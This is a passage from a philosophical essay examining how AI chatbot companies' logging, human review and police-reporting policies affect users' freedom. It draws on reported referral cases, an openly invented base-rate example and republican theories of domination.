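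How much anyone could do to the teacher therefore depends largely on how the company designs its logging. Short retention protects her best against threats that arise long after she wrote her chats. If the company has erased them, it can't give them to her husband's lawyer two years later, though it could have given them to someone the week after she wrote them. Exceptions to short retention weaken this protection. If Anthropic's software had flagged her question, the company could keep the text until about the time her husband sued.

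Deletion lets a user choose when her chats are erased, but this helps only if she remembers to delete them and the deletion works. Christakis compared the policies of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in early 2026 and found that chats a reviewer has read can be kept for up to three years after the user deletes them. With at least two of the providers, clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrides the user's decision to opt that conversation out of training, without warning her.

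A company could study how people use its chatbot by keeping only totals, such as how many people asked about alcohol this month. Nobody could identify the teacher from a large total, but someone might from a total for one small school. Software still has to process each conversation to count it, so this protects her only if the company then deletes the text.

Human review exposes her in a different way, because a reviewer might recognise her or learn something she wanted no person to know. All five providers reserve the right to let people read chats. According to Christakis, only Gemini prominently warns users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. The warning may make some users hold back, but it lets them protect themselves.

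All these protections depend on the company keeping its word. Some newer designs are meant to stop it from reading the conversation at all. Apple built its Private Cloud Compute servers so that they use a request only to answer it and can't keep it afterwards, and so that Apple can't see it. Meta describes a similar system for WhatsApp. If these systems work as described, the teacher regains nearly all of the lost combination, since she can ask without anyone else having a record to use. DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai protects her less. It hides her internet address from the company that runs the model, but that company still receives her words, which may include her name.

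Christakis proposes that every provider offer a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health, with no advertising, almost no training on the chats and very little human access. It could still remember a user's earlier chats, in a separate profile that the user controls. He would allow people to read sealed chats in exceptional cases, under strict criteria and with a record of who read them. If nobody at the company could ever read the chats, its staff couldn't review even a conversation in which someone was planning a murder.

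## Reporting users to the authorities

In April 2026, OpenAI set out how a conversation in which someone may be planning violence can reach the police. There are four stages:

1. Software scans users' messages and behaviour and flags possible violations. It combines several tools, including classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged messages together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag or escalate the case, and OpenAI bans the user if the violation is serious enough.
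3. A small share of cases get a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the hard ones.
4. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

Most cases stop earlier, and even a ban for violence usually stays between OpenAI and the user.

OpenAI calls its criteria for a referral "flexible", because a user who is about to attack someone may not mention the target, the means and the timing in a chat. That is reasonable, but it means that users can't work out from the published rules exactly what would get them reported. OpenAI's wording has also become firmer. In a 2025 post, the company said it "may refer" imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police (Al-Sibai, *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations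 to Law Enforcement*). By April 2026, it said that it does notify the police.

OpenAI treats users who may harm themselves differently. ChatGPT gives them local crisis resources, encourages them to talk to a professional or someone they trust, and in the most serious cases directs them to emergency help. According to *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet APPSO, OpenAI doesn't currently refer these cases to the police because the conversations are so private. In April it was also planning to let adults name a trusted contact, whom it could notify if they seemed to need support. This kind of reporting reduces users' freedom very little, since they choose who is notified and can choose nobody. Teenagers have less say. Constantin reports that since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their child's account over violence.

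### What the companies disclose

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, but it gave no totals for earlier quarters and no number of users to compare that figure with. As Rijo points out, the company also didn't say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to particular people, or how many led to arrests or charges. It did write that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports in support.

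OpenAI gives more detail about requests from governments. In the second half of 2025, it received 75 requests for the content of users' accounts and disclosed data in response to 62. It received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. In the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, there were 146 content requests, or about 73 a quarter. Unless that number rose sharply over the summer, OpenAI volunteered reports of possible violence more than twice as often as governments asked for the content of an account. However, outsiders can't see how often the police looked into one of OpenAI's reports and found nothing.

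Both numbers are tiny compared with the number of child-safety reports OpenAI makes. In the first half of 2026, it sent 126,597 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American nonprofit that runs the reporting hub for child sexual abuse material. Nearly all of OpenAI's known reports concern the sexual abuse of children, and very few concern planned attacks.

Brinsa (2026) writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic has published no threshold for calling the police. Its policies cover what the company may do with a conversation, but not who decides, how quickly, by what standard, or what happens to conversations that staff read and choose not to report. Brinsa describes two referrals, about six weeks apart.

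On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a Claude user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning and banned his account. He told a local news site that he had been joking, and as of 4 September the police had not arrested him. Anthropic had good reason to be cautious about a threat against its own staff, but it was hardly neutral in judging one.

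In the other case, a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude that she would shoot up the county sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, its staff read them, and the company told the police. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a charge of making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). The sheriff said she had told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

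### A guilty plea, a disputed case and a missed one

The clearest case for reporting is probably that of a 25-year-old Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida. His girlfriend left him in March 2026 and tried to block him, but he kept calling and texting her from temporary numbers. He also told ChatGPT that he would kill her by the end of the month. In one conversation, according to APPSO's account of the arrest warrant, he planned to wait for her outside her gym with flowers and, if she wouldn't take him back, to shoot her and then himself.

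OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the chats to the local sheriff. Detectives compared them with the texts he had sent her, judged the threat credible and arrested him on 29 May, about six days after they received the file. He spent two days in custody, and his employer later dismissed him. On 13 August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including stalking and making written threats. The judge withheld a formal conviction and gave him eight years' probation, the first two with an ankle monitor. He may not contact her or own a gun, though his lawyer said he had never had one.

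The case of a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo is much less settled, although OpenAI linked to a report of it as evidence that referrals work. For nearly two months he exchanged messages with ChatGPT that police describe as plans to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then kill himself. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry, and the authorities held him for 54 days. They released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. Demirel (2026), in *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi*, attributes the release to a delay in the investigation, so it doesn't mean he was cleared. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

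ChatGPT's missing replies could matter a good deal. BBC Mundo's *Le dijo a ChatGPT que quería matar a su hijo* quotes one message in which the farmer wanted to know where his desire to kill people came from. If ChatGPT had just asked him about his feelings, this might be closer to a therapy session than to a plan. Another message, in which he wrote that he had offered someone 50,000 to kill him and his son, is harder to read that way. Diniz (2026), in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, reports that experts question the limits of this kind of evidence and stress the need to examine whole conversations.

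OpenAI has also faced criticism for not reporting someone. In June 2025 it banned a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had written about gun violence. About a dozen employees took part in the review, according to APPSO, but the company decided her messages weren't a credible and imminent threat and didn't tell the police. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then six people at a secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the Canadian authorities only after the killings. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April, a few days before the company published its four-stage process.

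Some critics thought that OpenAI's threshold for reporting was too high, and others that nobody outside the company could see how it applied the threshold. No one can know whether a report would have prevented the shooting. About eight months passed between the ban and the attack, and the police would have needed to find something they could act on, but a report would have given them the chance to investigate.

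### When a threat reduces freedom

A policy of reporting users attaches a possible penalty to asking a question, though users can still ask it and the model may even answer. Attaching a penalty doesn't by itself obviously make anyone less free. A shop also attaches a price to everything it sells, and few people would say that it threatens its customers by charging £5 for a sandwich.

On Carter's measure, a threat and a price differ only in degree, since both take away a combination of actions: eating the sandwich and keeping the £5, or asking the question and staying out of a cell. Someone who is £5 poorer can still do nearly everything she could do before, but a farmer in custody for 54 days can't bring in a crop, visit a friend or do almost anything else he might have combined with sending those messages. On this view, saying that a penalty "only raises the price" amounts to saying that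 it takes away little freedom.

Many philosophers want a sharper line between offers and threats, and they usually draw it by asking whether the proposal would make the person better or worse off. A shopkeeper offers to make a customer better off than she would be if they had never met. Someone who makes a threat proposes to make her worse off unless she does as he wants. By this test, reporting is a threat, because the police would normally have left the user alone. The baseline problem comes back, though. If we think anyone who learns of a murder plan would normally call the police, the company has only declined to do the user the unusual favour of keeping quiet.

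A penalty also differs from a price because paying a price gives permission. A driver who pays for a parking space may stay there, but a driver who pays a parking fine does not get that permission, even if she is rich enough to treat the two alike. A user cannot buy permission from OpenAI to keep planning a murder. If the police take a report seriously, they will try to stop the murder, and even the strictest causal view of freedom counts that as prevention. So for a user who really intends to kill, reporting does more than add a penalty.

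The chance of a penalty matters as well as its severity. Under graded availability, if one innocent user in a million is reported for asking about violence, the option of asking without trouble from the police has a grade of 0.999999 for the average user, so she has lost almost no freedom, however terrible an arrest would be.

Users also have to know about a threat for it to influence them. OpenAI's newer warnings interrupt users who try to find child sexual abuse material, explain the consequences and point to sources of help, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. If the user keeps trying, OpenAI may close the account or report them.

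The woman in Bonita Springs was apparently unaware that Anthropic's staff could read her chats. If so, the policy can't have worked as a threat. Under it, she couldn't both write those messages and stay out of custody, but she had no chance to choose between them. A warning on the Saturday morning might have led her to stop. It might also have led someone with a real plan to delete the app and continue in private, which is presumably why a company would hesitate to give one.

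### The guilty, the wrongly flagged and everyone else

The analyst lost a great deal of freedom. The court restricted where he could go, whom he could contact and what he could own, and in the neutral sense of "freedom" these are losses even if he deserved all of them. But the report may not have left him with fewer options overall. The plan he described to ChatGPT ended with his own death, and if he would have carried it out, he now has far more options than he would have had without the report.

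Reporting him may also have preserved nearly every option his former girlfriend has, since murder would have left her with none. A measure that adds up everyone's freedom could therefore easily show a gain from reporting him, even if he lost freedom, because she stood to lose more.

An innocent user whom the company reports by mistake gets no such benefit. She may lose her account and have to explain herself to detectives, and she could spend weeks in a cell. The company could say that it only passed on information and the police did the rest, but this defence is weaker than the non-assistance argument it resembles. If a customer tells a bouncer that the man beside him has a knife, and the bouncer throws the man out, the customer can hardly excuse himself by saying that he only spoke. On the causal view, the innocent user is unfree whoever called the police, because they are holding her.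 Under Miller's test, the company can share responsibility for her detention, because it knew what a report might lead to.

A reviewer might understand a threat correctly and still send the police to the wrong person. Al-Sibai raised the possibility of "swatting", in which someone poses as another person and types violent threats so that armed police will raid the victim's home.

Everyone else keeps nearly all of their options and gains some protection from attack. What they lose is the assurance that they can confide a violent thought and have it go no further. This matters little to most people, but it may matter a lot to someone who has such thoughts and wants to be rid of them. APPSO compares the problem to psychotherapy, where patients speak frankly partly because they expect confidentiality. A man who wants to know where his desire to kill comes from has more need of a frank conversation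 than most users, and more reason to avoid one. (The wider deterrence of lawful questions works in the same way as with logging.)

Outsiders often can't easily tell which group a reported person belongs to. The San Francisco user may have been joking, the woman in Bonita Springs may only have been venting, and no court appears to have decided whether the farmer is guilty.

### How often reports would be wrong

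A system that is rarely wrong about any one person can still report mostly innocent people if very few users are planning anything. All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that a chatbot has 100 million users and that 50 of them are planning violence. The software flags 98% of the planners and only 1 in 10,000 of the other users:

- True flags: 0.98 × 50 = 49
- False flags: 99,999,950 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 10,000

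Only about one flag in 205 is correct. Reviewers then read every flagged conversation, and they pass on 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones:

- Correct reports: 0.9 × 49 ≈ 44
- False reports: 0.01 × 10,000 ≈ 100

About 31% of the 144 reports are correct. The system also misses six of the 50 planners, one because the software doesn't flag him and five because a reviewer dismisses the flag. The total of 144 reports is fairly close to OpenAI's figure of more than 200, but that doesn't show how many of OpenAI's referrals were correct.

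The share of correct reports is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Correct reports | False reports | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 44 | 100 | 31% |
| Reviewers pass on 0.1% of false flags | 44 | 10 | 82% |
| Reviewers pass on 5% of false flags | 44 | 500 | 8% |
| Only 5 users are planning violence | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| Reviewers pass on 98% of true flags and 3% of false ones | 48 | 300 | 14% |

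The last row shows roughly what happens if a company lowers its reporting threshold after a case like Tumbler Ridge. The company catches about four more planners and reports 200 more innocent people. Many people would accept that exchange if each of the four would have killed someone and the police only had a polite conversation with each of the 200 at the door, but far fewer would accept it if the 200 each spent 54 days in custody.

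Much therefore depends on the reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with millions of messages. Overworked reviewers could forward a flag they haven't read properly or dismiss one that deserved careful thought.

Real flags can also be much more accurate than the invented ones. When OpenAI gave other companies its new classifier for images of child sexual abuse, one company's reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags, according to Newsroom America. At another, one flagged case in four led to a ban. Reviewers can check these flags by looking at the image, but they can't tell from a chat whether a user will carry out a threat. The example leaves out this difficulty by assuming that exactly 50 people are planning violence. The analyst pleaded guilty to stalking and threats, but it is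 still unclear whether he would have shot anyone.

A report with a 31% chance of being right is well worth a detective's time. It is far too weak to justify a conviction, but the police can look for other evidence before they arrest anyone, as they did when they compared the analyst's chats with his texts. The harm to innocent users depends largely on how much the police check before making an arrest.

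The harm also won't fall evenly. In the original example, the company reports one innocent user in a million. Suppose half of the false flags fall on 100,000 people who regularly write about violence, such as crime novelists. Each of them then has a 1 in 20 chance of being flagged and a 1 in 2,000 chance of being reported, while the remaining innocent users each have about a 1 in 2 million chance of being reported. A careful reviewer would probably recognise the courthouse bombing as fiction, so the novelist's chance of being reported should be lower than 1 in 2,000. But she depends on the reviewer being careful, unlike someone who only asks ChatGPT for recipes.

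## Domination: being subject to another's unchecked power

Even if a careful reviewer recognises that the novelist's bombing is fiction and leaves her alone, republican theorists would object that she still depends on him to be careful and on his employer to keep wanting him to be careful. They call this dependence domination and count it as a loss of freedom.

### Pettit's three clauses

The usual definition comes from an article that Philip Pettit published in 1996. According to *Liberdade como antipoder* (Pettit, 2010), its Portuguese translation, one person dominates another to the extent that:

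1. he has the capacity to interfere with her;
2. he can do so with impunity and at will;
3. he can do so in certain choices that she is in a position to make.

The kindly master meets all three conditions. He could whip his slave tomorrow, he would need no reason and face no punishment, and his power covers nearly everything the slave might choose to do.

Pettit uses "interference" to mean a more or less intentional attempt to make someone's choices worse. It includes force, threats and manipulation, but not accidents or rewards. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024) distinguishes three ways of interfering with an option: removing it, penalizing it, or misrepresenting it. This is much broader than the strict causal view, on which only prevention counts. If a company trains its model to pass off a vague answer as a full one, the company misrepresents the user's options,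 so Pettit can say that it interferes with her.

Withholding help can also count as interference. Pettit's example is a pharmacist who, for no good reason, refuses to sell a medicine that a customer urgently needs. Whether a refusal counts depends on what people normally expect in that context, and they expect pharmacists to sell medicine. By the same reasoning, a company whose chatbot usually answers medical questions might interfere with a patient by refusing to tell her the safe dose, while a refusal to plan the courthouse bombing probably isn't interference. The pharmacist example is hard to reconcile with Pettit's claim that interference needn't be wrong. He says that I interfere with you if I occupy the only phone box to stop you making a call, even if I have every right to be there. If so, it is unclear why it should matter whether the pharmacist has a good reason.

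For Pettit, one party dominates another only if its capacity to interfere is ready for use. A company that stores users' chats only has to look at them, whereas a company that keeps no chats would first have to start storing them.

Someone acts with impunity if he faces no penalty, loses no benefit and answers to nobody. He acts at will if he can start whenever he likes, without waiting for an event that entitles him to. The clause about "certain choices" allows for power over only part of someone's life. A husband may dominate his wife only at home, and an employer may dominate a worker only at work. A chatbot company's power over a user mostly concerns what she does with the chatbot, but her records can extend that power well beyond it, as they did for the farmer in Espírito Santo.

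### Rules or control

Republicans often call this kind of power "arbitrary", but it can be predictable. A slave who has learned his master's moods can predict him quite well and is still at his mercy. Power can also be discretionary without being arbitrary, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, because an agency such as the Federal Reserve can have wide discretion and still have to answer for how it pursues the goals that Congress gave it. "Arbitrary" doesn't mean unjust either, since that definition would bring back the problem with Locke's fence.

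The political theorist Frank Lovett thinks power is arbitrary to the extent that effective rules, procedures or goals, known to everyone concerned, don't reliably constrain it. Pettit thinks it is arbitrary to the extent that the people subject to it don't control it, directly or indirectly. In his example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. If she asks for it without notice and Bob refuses, he interferes with her but doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions.

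These accounts can lead to different conclusions about AI companies. If an industry association wrote and published detailed rules on refusals and reports, and reliably punished any company that broke them, the companies would have little arbitrary power left on Lovett's account. On Pettit's, users would still be subject to power they didn't control, since they had no say in the rules. If users instead elected a panel that could overturn any refusal or ban but had no written rules, they would be less dominated on Pettit's account than on Lovett's, because they would control the panel even though they couldn't predict its decisions.

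A policy that a company writes for itself and can rewrite satisfies neither account. Republicans generally deny that self-restraint reduces domination, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018). Pettit makes an exception only for internal obstacles that disable someone, as a phobia might. This view marks an important difference between a company that promises not to read chats and one that can't read them, though it seems harsh on a company that has always kept its promises. If Apple's Private Cloud Compute works as Apple describes, Apple has given up the power to read the requests the system handles. Even if Apple redesigned the servers next year, it still couldn't read this year's requests.

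### How domination comes in degrees

Domination can be more or less intense and more or less extensive. Pettit's 2024 chapter lists several ways in which it can vary, including whether the power is lasting or a matter of luck, what kind of interference it allows, and how many obstacles stand in the way. It also matters how easily interference comes to the person who has the power. Three of these differences are especially useful for judging AI companies:

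- *How many choices the power covers.* A company has more power over someone whose email, files and job applications all run through its AI agent than over someone who asks it for limericks, even if both users accepted the same terms.
- *How severe the interference could be.* Declining one request is mild, closing an account is worse, and a report that leads to an arrest is worse still.
- *How weak the checks are.* A right of appeal helps, but it helps much less if the people who made the decision also hear the appeal.

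Pettit doesn't combine these into a score, and he thinks adding up a person's undominated choices misses the point. He asks instead whether she has the status of a free person, which requires adequate protection, equal to everyone else's, in an adequate range of choices, made up of basic liberties such as speech, association, movement and choosing one's work. Under his "eyeball test", protection is adequate if people can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere.

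Limiting the complaint to basic liberties helps with the problem philosophers call "cheap domination". If any unchecked power over any choice were a serious wrong, domination would be so common that it would hardly be worth complaining about. A company's power to stop its AI from writing limericks gives users no reason to fear it, but its power to pass on their most private messages or close an account they need for work might.

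### A permissive company with a free hand

Suppose one company refuses a tenth of lawful requests, under rules that an independent board must approve, and lets users appeal to the board. A second company refuses one lawful request in a thousand and has never reported anyone, but it can change its rules overnight, read any stored chat and close any account without giving a reason. Today, the second company's users face less interference and have more options. They are also subject to more domination, because its managers can withdraw this generous service whenever they choose.

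That doesn't settle which company a user should prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary community in which strict but non-arbitrary rules regulate every detail of people's lives. Nobody there is subject to arbitrary power, but most of us wouldn't want to live there. This suggests that being left alone has some value of its own, whether or not republicans call it freedom.

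Real companies resemble the permissive one in some respects, since they can change what their models refuse without notice, let staff read chats, and keep their criteria for reporting loose or unpublished. But none has a slave owner's impunity, because customers can leave and courts can sometimes intervene.

The novelist may start to behave like a slave who keeps his master in a good mood. She begins every message by explaining that she writes thrillers, and she avoids naming real courthouses or joking about explosives. The model never refuses her, so judging by refusals alone, she is doing well. A republican would ask why she has to be so careful. Her caution is a sign of domination only if she is careful because of what the company could do to her, since she might explain herself just as fully to a human researcher to get better help.

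### Fixed rules and human reviewers

A company could end the novelist's dependence on a reviewer by letting software decide. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue that governments can reduce domination in roughly this way. On Pettit's definition only agents can dominate, and software that applies rules has no will of its own. It also leaves officials no discretion, so people can find out in advance how they will be treated. And nobody has to try to please it, because its decisions can't depend on mood or on anyone's politeness.

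They contrast this with police searches based on "reasonable suspicion". Even if citizens had an equal say in adopting this standard and can challenge any search, the standard is so vague that the authorities will often defer to the officer, so a person he stops still depends on his will. OpenAI's flexible criteria for reporting give its reviewers a similar power.

The October limits on details of past attacks are closer to a fixed rule, since they apply whatever the user's reason. A historian can't get an exception by explaining her purpose, but she also doesn't need anyone's approval. If a reviewer could make exceptions for historians he found convincing, she would probably have more options but would also be more subject to his judgment. Whether the exception would make her freer therefore depends on which of the two measures is used.

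Sparks and Jayaram argue that even if software just carries out its designer's will, the designer decides in general and in advance rather than case by case. They quote Lovett, who observes that once a powerful group has to follow public rules, the people under it can make plans and needn't "curry favor". But they accept that automation does much more for freedom if the people's representatives adopt the system, citizens can contest its decisions, and it relies only on reasons that everyone can accept. A bank that automates its loan decisions without meeting these conditions only encodes the bankers' interests. Chatbot refusals look much more like the bank's decisions than like a legislature's. Automating them moves discretion from the reviewers to the people who train the model, and those people can change the model for everyone at once.

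Language models also don't apply rules very consistently. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, wrote some of the flyers criticising Shigeru Ishiba and refused to write the others. Presumably nobody at Anthropic chose which ones it would refuse, so the variation isn't domination by Pettit's definition. But the user still loses the predictability that Sparks and Jayaram hoped for.

Sparks and Jayaram themselves also worry that automation makes it harder to blame anyone for a mistake. If a reviewer wrongly reports the novelist, she can blame him, and he may feel ashamed. If a classifier does it, she can't sensibly resent it, and its designers can say that they didn't foresee her case. Sparks and Jayaram suspect that this loss of mutual accountability matters in a democracy, but they aren't sure how much.

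A simpler reason to keep the reviewers in reporting decisions is that they dismissed nearly all of the false flags in the invented example of 100 million users. Removing them would free innocent users from depending on a stranger's judgment, but it would also send the police to thousands more of those users.

### From social media to chatbots

Hamilton argues that private companies' algorithms already dominate people, citing digital advertising and social media. He considers this compatible with Sparks and Jayaram's argument, since they admit that automation can also make domination worse. The companies' algorithms influence what people do and think for the companies' benefit, and users have little power to hold anyone accountable. The algorithms also let technology executives and foreign actors influence elections. Governments struggle to respond because the companies operate in many countries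 and change their products quickly.

One of Hamilton's examples is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because he fears that targeted advertisements will appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. Like the novelist, he changes his behaviour before anything has happened. But the example is weaker than it seems, because Hamilton follows Pettit in excluding accidental interference, such as unknowingly taking someone's favourite seat on the Metro. The advertiser wants to sell rings and would spoil the surprise only by accident. A better argument for domination would be that the company knows what the man is buying and could deliberately use this against him.

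That version of the argument easily applies to chatbots. People tell chatbots things they haven't told their doctors, so a company that stores their chats could do more to them than an advertiser who knows about a ring. The concern about influence on people's thinking also applies. A social media algorithm mostly chooses among things other people wrote, whereas a chatbot writes the answer itself, and a user who asks only one chatbot may have nothing to compare it with. But she chooses the question and can argue with the reply, which gives her some control that a person scrolling through a feed lacks.

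The political argument depends on what the company can do. The pattern the Oversight Board found, in which models protect some governments from criticism more than others, is not interference in Pettit's sense if nobody intended it. But a company that can retrain its model could produce such a pattern on purpose, for millions of people at once, and republicans object to that power even if the company never uses it.

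### Is domination just a risk of interference?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think the older idea of freedom can already explain what is wrong with domination. Most slaves can't both defy their master and go unpunished, so they have lost a combination of actions, even if they always obey and he never touches them. If the master is likely to turn cruel later, Carter's measure discounts the slave's options by that probability. This leaves only the master who would never interfere, whatever the slave did. Carter and Kramer can say that his slave's position is appalling in ways other than a loss of freedom.

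Some invented numbers help to show what is in dispute. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a kindly master will want to interfere this year, and that nothing would stop him. A hostile employer has a 50% chance of wanting to interfere, but the law would stop him 49 times out of 50. The probability of interference is the same:

- Kindly master: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01
- Hostile employer: 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01

If only the probability of interference matters, the slave and the worker are equally free in this respect. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, instead want people to have the best possible chance of escaping interference if someone more powerful turns against them, however unlikely that is. On that test, the worker's chance is 98% and the slave's is zero.

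Carter could answer that the test ignores half of the relevant information. In *The Republican Dilemma*, Moen (2020) defends Carter's claim that the two ideas lead to the same judgments about how free people are and how to promote freedom. A government that gives people the protection Pettit wants also makes interference less likely. Moen thinks republicans can avoid this result only by counting fewer things as interference and then demanding stronger protection against the rest. That would require shaping citizens' preferences more than a society with many ways of life could accept.

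Republicans reply that they care about how a person comes to be safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes their aim as making the master less of a master rather than a better person. This leads to different advice in some cases. If an AI company replaced its careless reviewers with conscientious ones, Carter would count the whole reduction in risk as a gain in freedom, while Pettit would count none of it unless the company also lost some of its power. It is hard to believe that the gain is zero. But a company can change its staff, owners or policies, so a user who relies on its goodwill for ten years takes a risk that nobody can estimate well. That risk is a reason to want outside checks on the company, whichever view is right.

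### Can anyone be free from domination?

If people who depend on others' goodwill are not free, perhaps nobody can be free. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, imagines three masters, any two of whom could overpower a slave, though none could do it alone. If one master is hostile and the others are kind, the slave depends on the kind ones. Simpson argues that he is just as unfree if all three are kind, because only their goodwill keeps them from joining forces. Everyone lives among people who could join forces against them. A state can protect each person from the others, but then somebody has to restrain the state. Republicans give that job to the people, who could also overpower any individual if they are strong enough to resist a government. If Simpson is right, no set of checks on AI companies could leave their users free, so it is pointless to complain that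 the companies dominate them.

Lovett and Pettit reply that a group can't necessarily do something just because its members could do it if they all wanted to. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening and two neighbours who would each like to attack her but couldn't manage it alone. The neighbours can't attack her together unless each knows what the other wants and they have an obvious plan for joining forces. A group has the power to interfere only when a shared wish to interfere is all its members lack. In the American South in the early 20th century, white customers in a café often had this power over a Black man who came in for coffee, since any of them could tell him to leave and count on the others for support. Citizens of a healthy democracy know how to resist their government together, but they have no comparable plan for attacking any given person.

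This seems to me the right answer to Simpson's general claim, but it makes probability harder to dismiss in the case of the kindly master. Lovett and Pettit concede that the slave may have good reason to fear masters who could easily agree on a plan, even though those masters don't yet dominate him. His reason for fear is the probability that they will.

Unlike the jogger's neighbours, an AI company has managers, staff and software for acting together, so it could close the novelist's account as soon as it decided to. Users who boycotted the company, however, might restrain it without gaining any power to cut off the novelist themselves. Lovett and Pettit mention consumer boycotts as an example of people acting together for one limited purpose.

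### Unfree or inferior?

The philosopher Niko Kolodny agrees that something is wrong with having a kindly master, but he thinks the real complaint is inferiority. Pettit (2026) sets out this view and replies to it in *Domination and Subordination*. Kolodny holds that everyone has a claim against standing below another person in a social hierarchy. A person may stand below someone because he has power over her, because he has more power over third parties than she does, or because other people respect her less for no good reason. This counts as subordination only if people register it in some way. For example, the stronger person might use or welcome his power, or the weaker one might show fear or gratitude. Subordination is less objectionable if it is brief, limited or easy to escape.

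By this standard, most chatbot users have little to complain about. Kolodny thinks it is a category mistake to rank a person below an organisation, so nobody can be inferior to OpenAI. The novelist could be inferior to the individuals who make its decisions, but she has never met her reviewer, he deals with her for only a few minutes, and she may not know he exists. Most of the people DuckDuckGo surveyed didn't know the police can subpoena AI chats, so they could hardly have felt inferior because of it.

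Domination doesn't depend on what users know. Pettit says that only the powerful party must be aware of its power. A user who finds out that a company could have read her chats all last year learns that she was less free then than she thought. This seems a clear advantage of the republican view when most people haven't heard of the power in question.

Pettit also objects that Kolodny asks too little of the law. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If Torvald were entirely well-meaning and regretted having this power, she might no longer be subordinate to him, but he would still have it. If subordination requires her to submit, she could end it by defying him, so Kolodny's view might lead us to blame her for not trying.

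Kolodny objects that republicans worry about things that merely might happen. Pettit answers by distinguishing what an existing agent can do from the possibility that such an agent will appear. A company that stores the novelist's chats can read them now. Another company might someday buy the first and read them, but it has no power over her yet. That is only a risk, and she should worry about it in proportion to how likely it is.

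Pettit concludes that non-domination and non-subordination are two separate ideals, and that slavery involves enough wrongs to support both. Some republicans are closer to Kolodny than Pettit is. Sparks and Jayaram describe Dorothea Gädeke's example of a mugger who waits in a park in a sexist society and could overpower men and women alike. Gädeke thinks he doesn't dominate the men, because the authorities would punish him effectively for attacking them. If she is right, two users may not be equally free even if a company can report them equally easily. For example, a professor is in a better position than a teenager if the police would believe only the professor's explanation.

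## When the gatekeeper is a private company

A defender of AI companies can argue that private policies on refusals, logs and reports hardly threaten a user's freedom, because no company has much power over her. Unlike a slave, who can't leave his master, she can stop using ChatGPT. She also agreed to OpenAI's terms when she signed up, and if OpenAI refuses her, its rivals would presumably want her as a customer.

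### What agreeing to the terms changes

A man at a silent retreat hands his phone to the staff, who lock it in a safe until Sunday. On Saturday he can't ring his wife. He agreed to this, so he has no complaint, but on the causal view of freedom other people are still preventing him from making the call. His consent helps to justify the restriction but doesn't remove it. If the staff would return the phone whenever he asked, he would have lost very little, but the reason would be that he could change his mind, not that he had agreed.

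Consent doesn't end domination either, since a man who sold himself into slavery would still be a slave. But submitting to another person's discretion sometimes seems harmless. Taylor (2013), in *Market Freedom as Antipower*, gives the example of a diner at a sushi restaurant who orders omakase, which leaves the choice of food to the chef. Taylor thinks the chef's power isn't arbitrary as long as the diner expects to benefit from it, can eat elsewhere, and shares an understanding with the chef about its limits, such as that the chef may not serve a burrito.

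The novelist expects to benefit from ChatGPT, and she has other chatbots to try. But a user can't agree to a limit that nobody has told her about, and DuckDuckGo's survey suggested that chatbot users often don't know the limits. Many people also use OpenAI's models through other companies' apps, where the developer's instructions override the user's. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that users may be unaware of these instructions.

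### What leaving requires

Republicans who defend markets rely much more on exit than on consent. Pettit has written that in a well-functioning labour market nobody would be at the mercy of a particular master, because anyone could find work elsewhere. Taylor goes further and argues that republicans should value competitive markets for the same reason they value the rule of law. In a perfectly competitive market, an employer who underpays his workers loses them to another firm, so he has no discretion over wages. In Butte, Montana, where the Anaconda Copper Mining Company dominated the labour market for decades, workers had almost nowhere else to go. Taylor says that if such a company pays more than it has to, the extra is a kind of charity.

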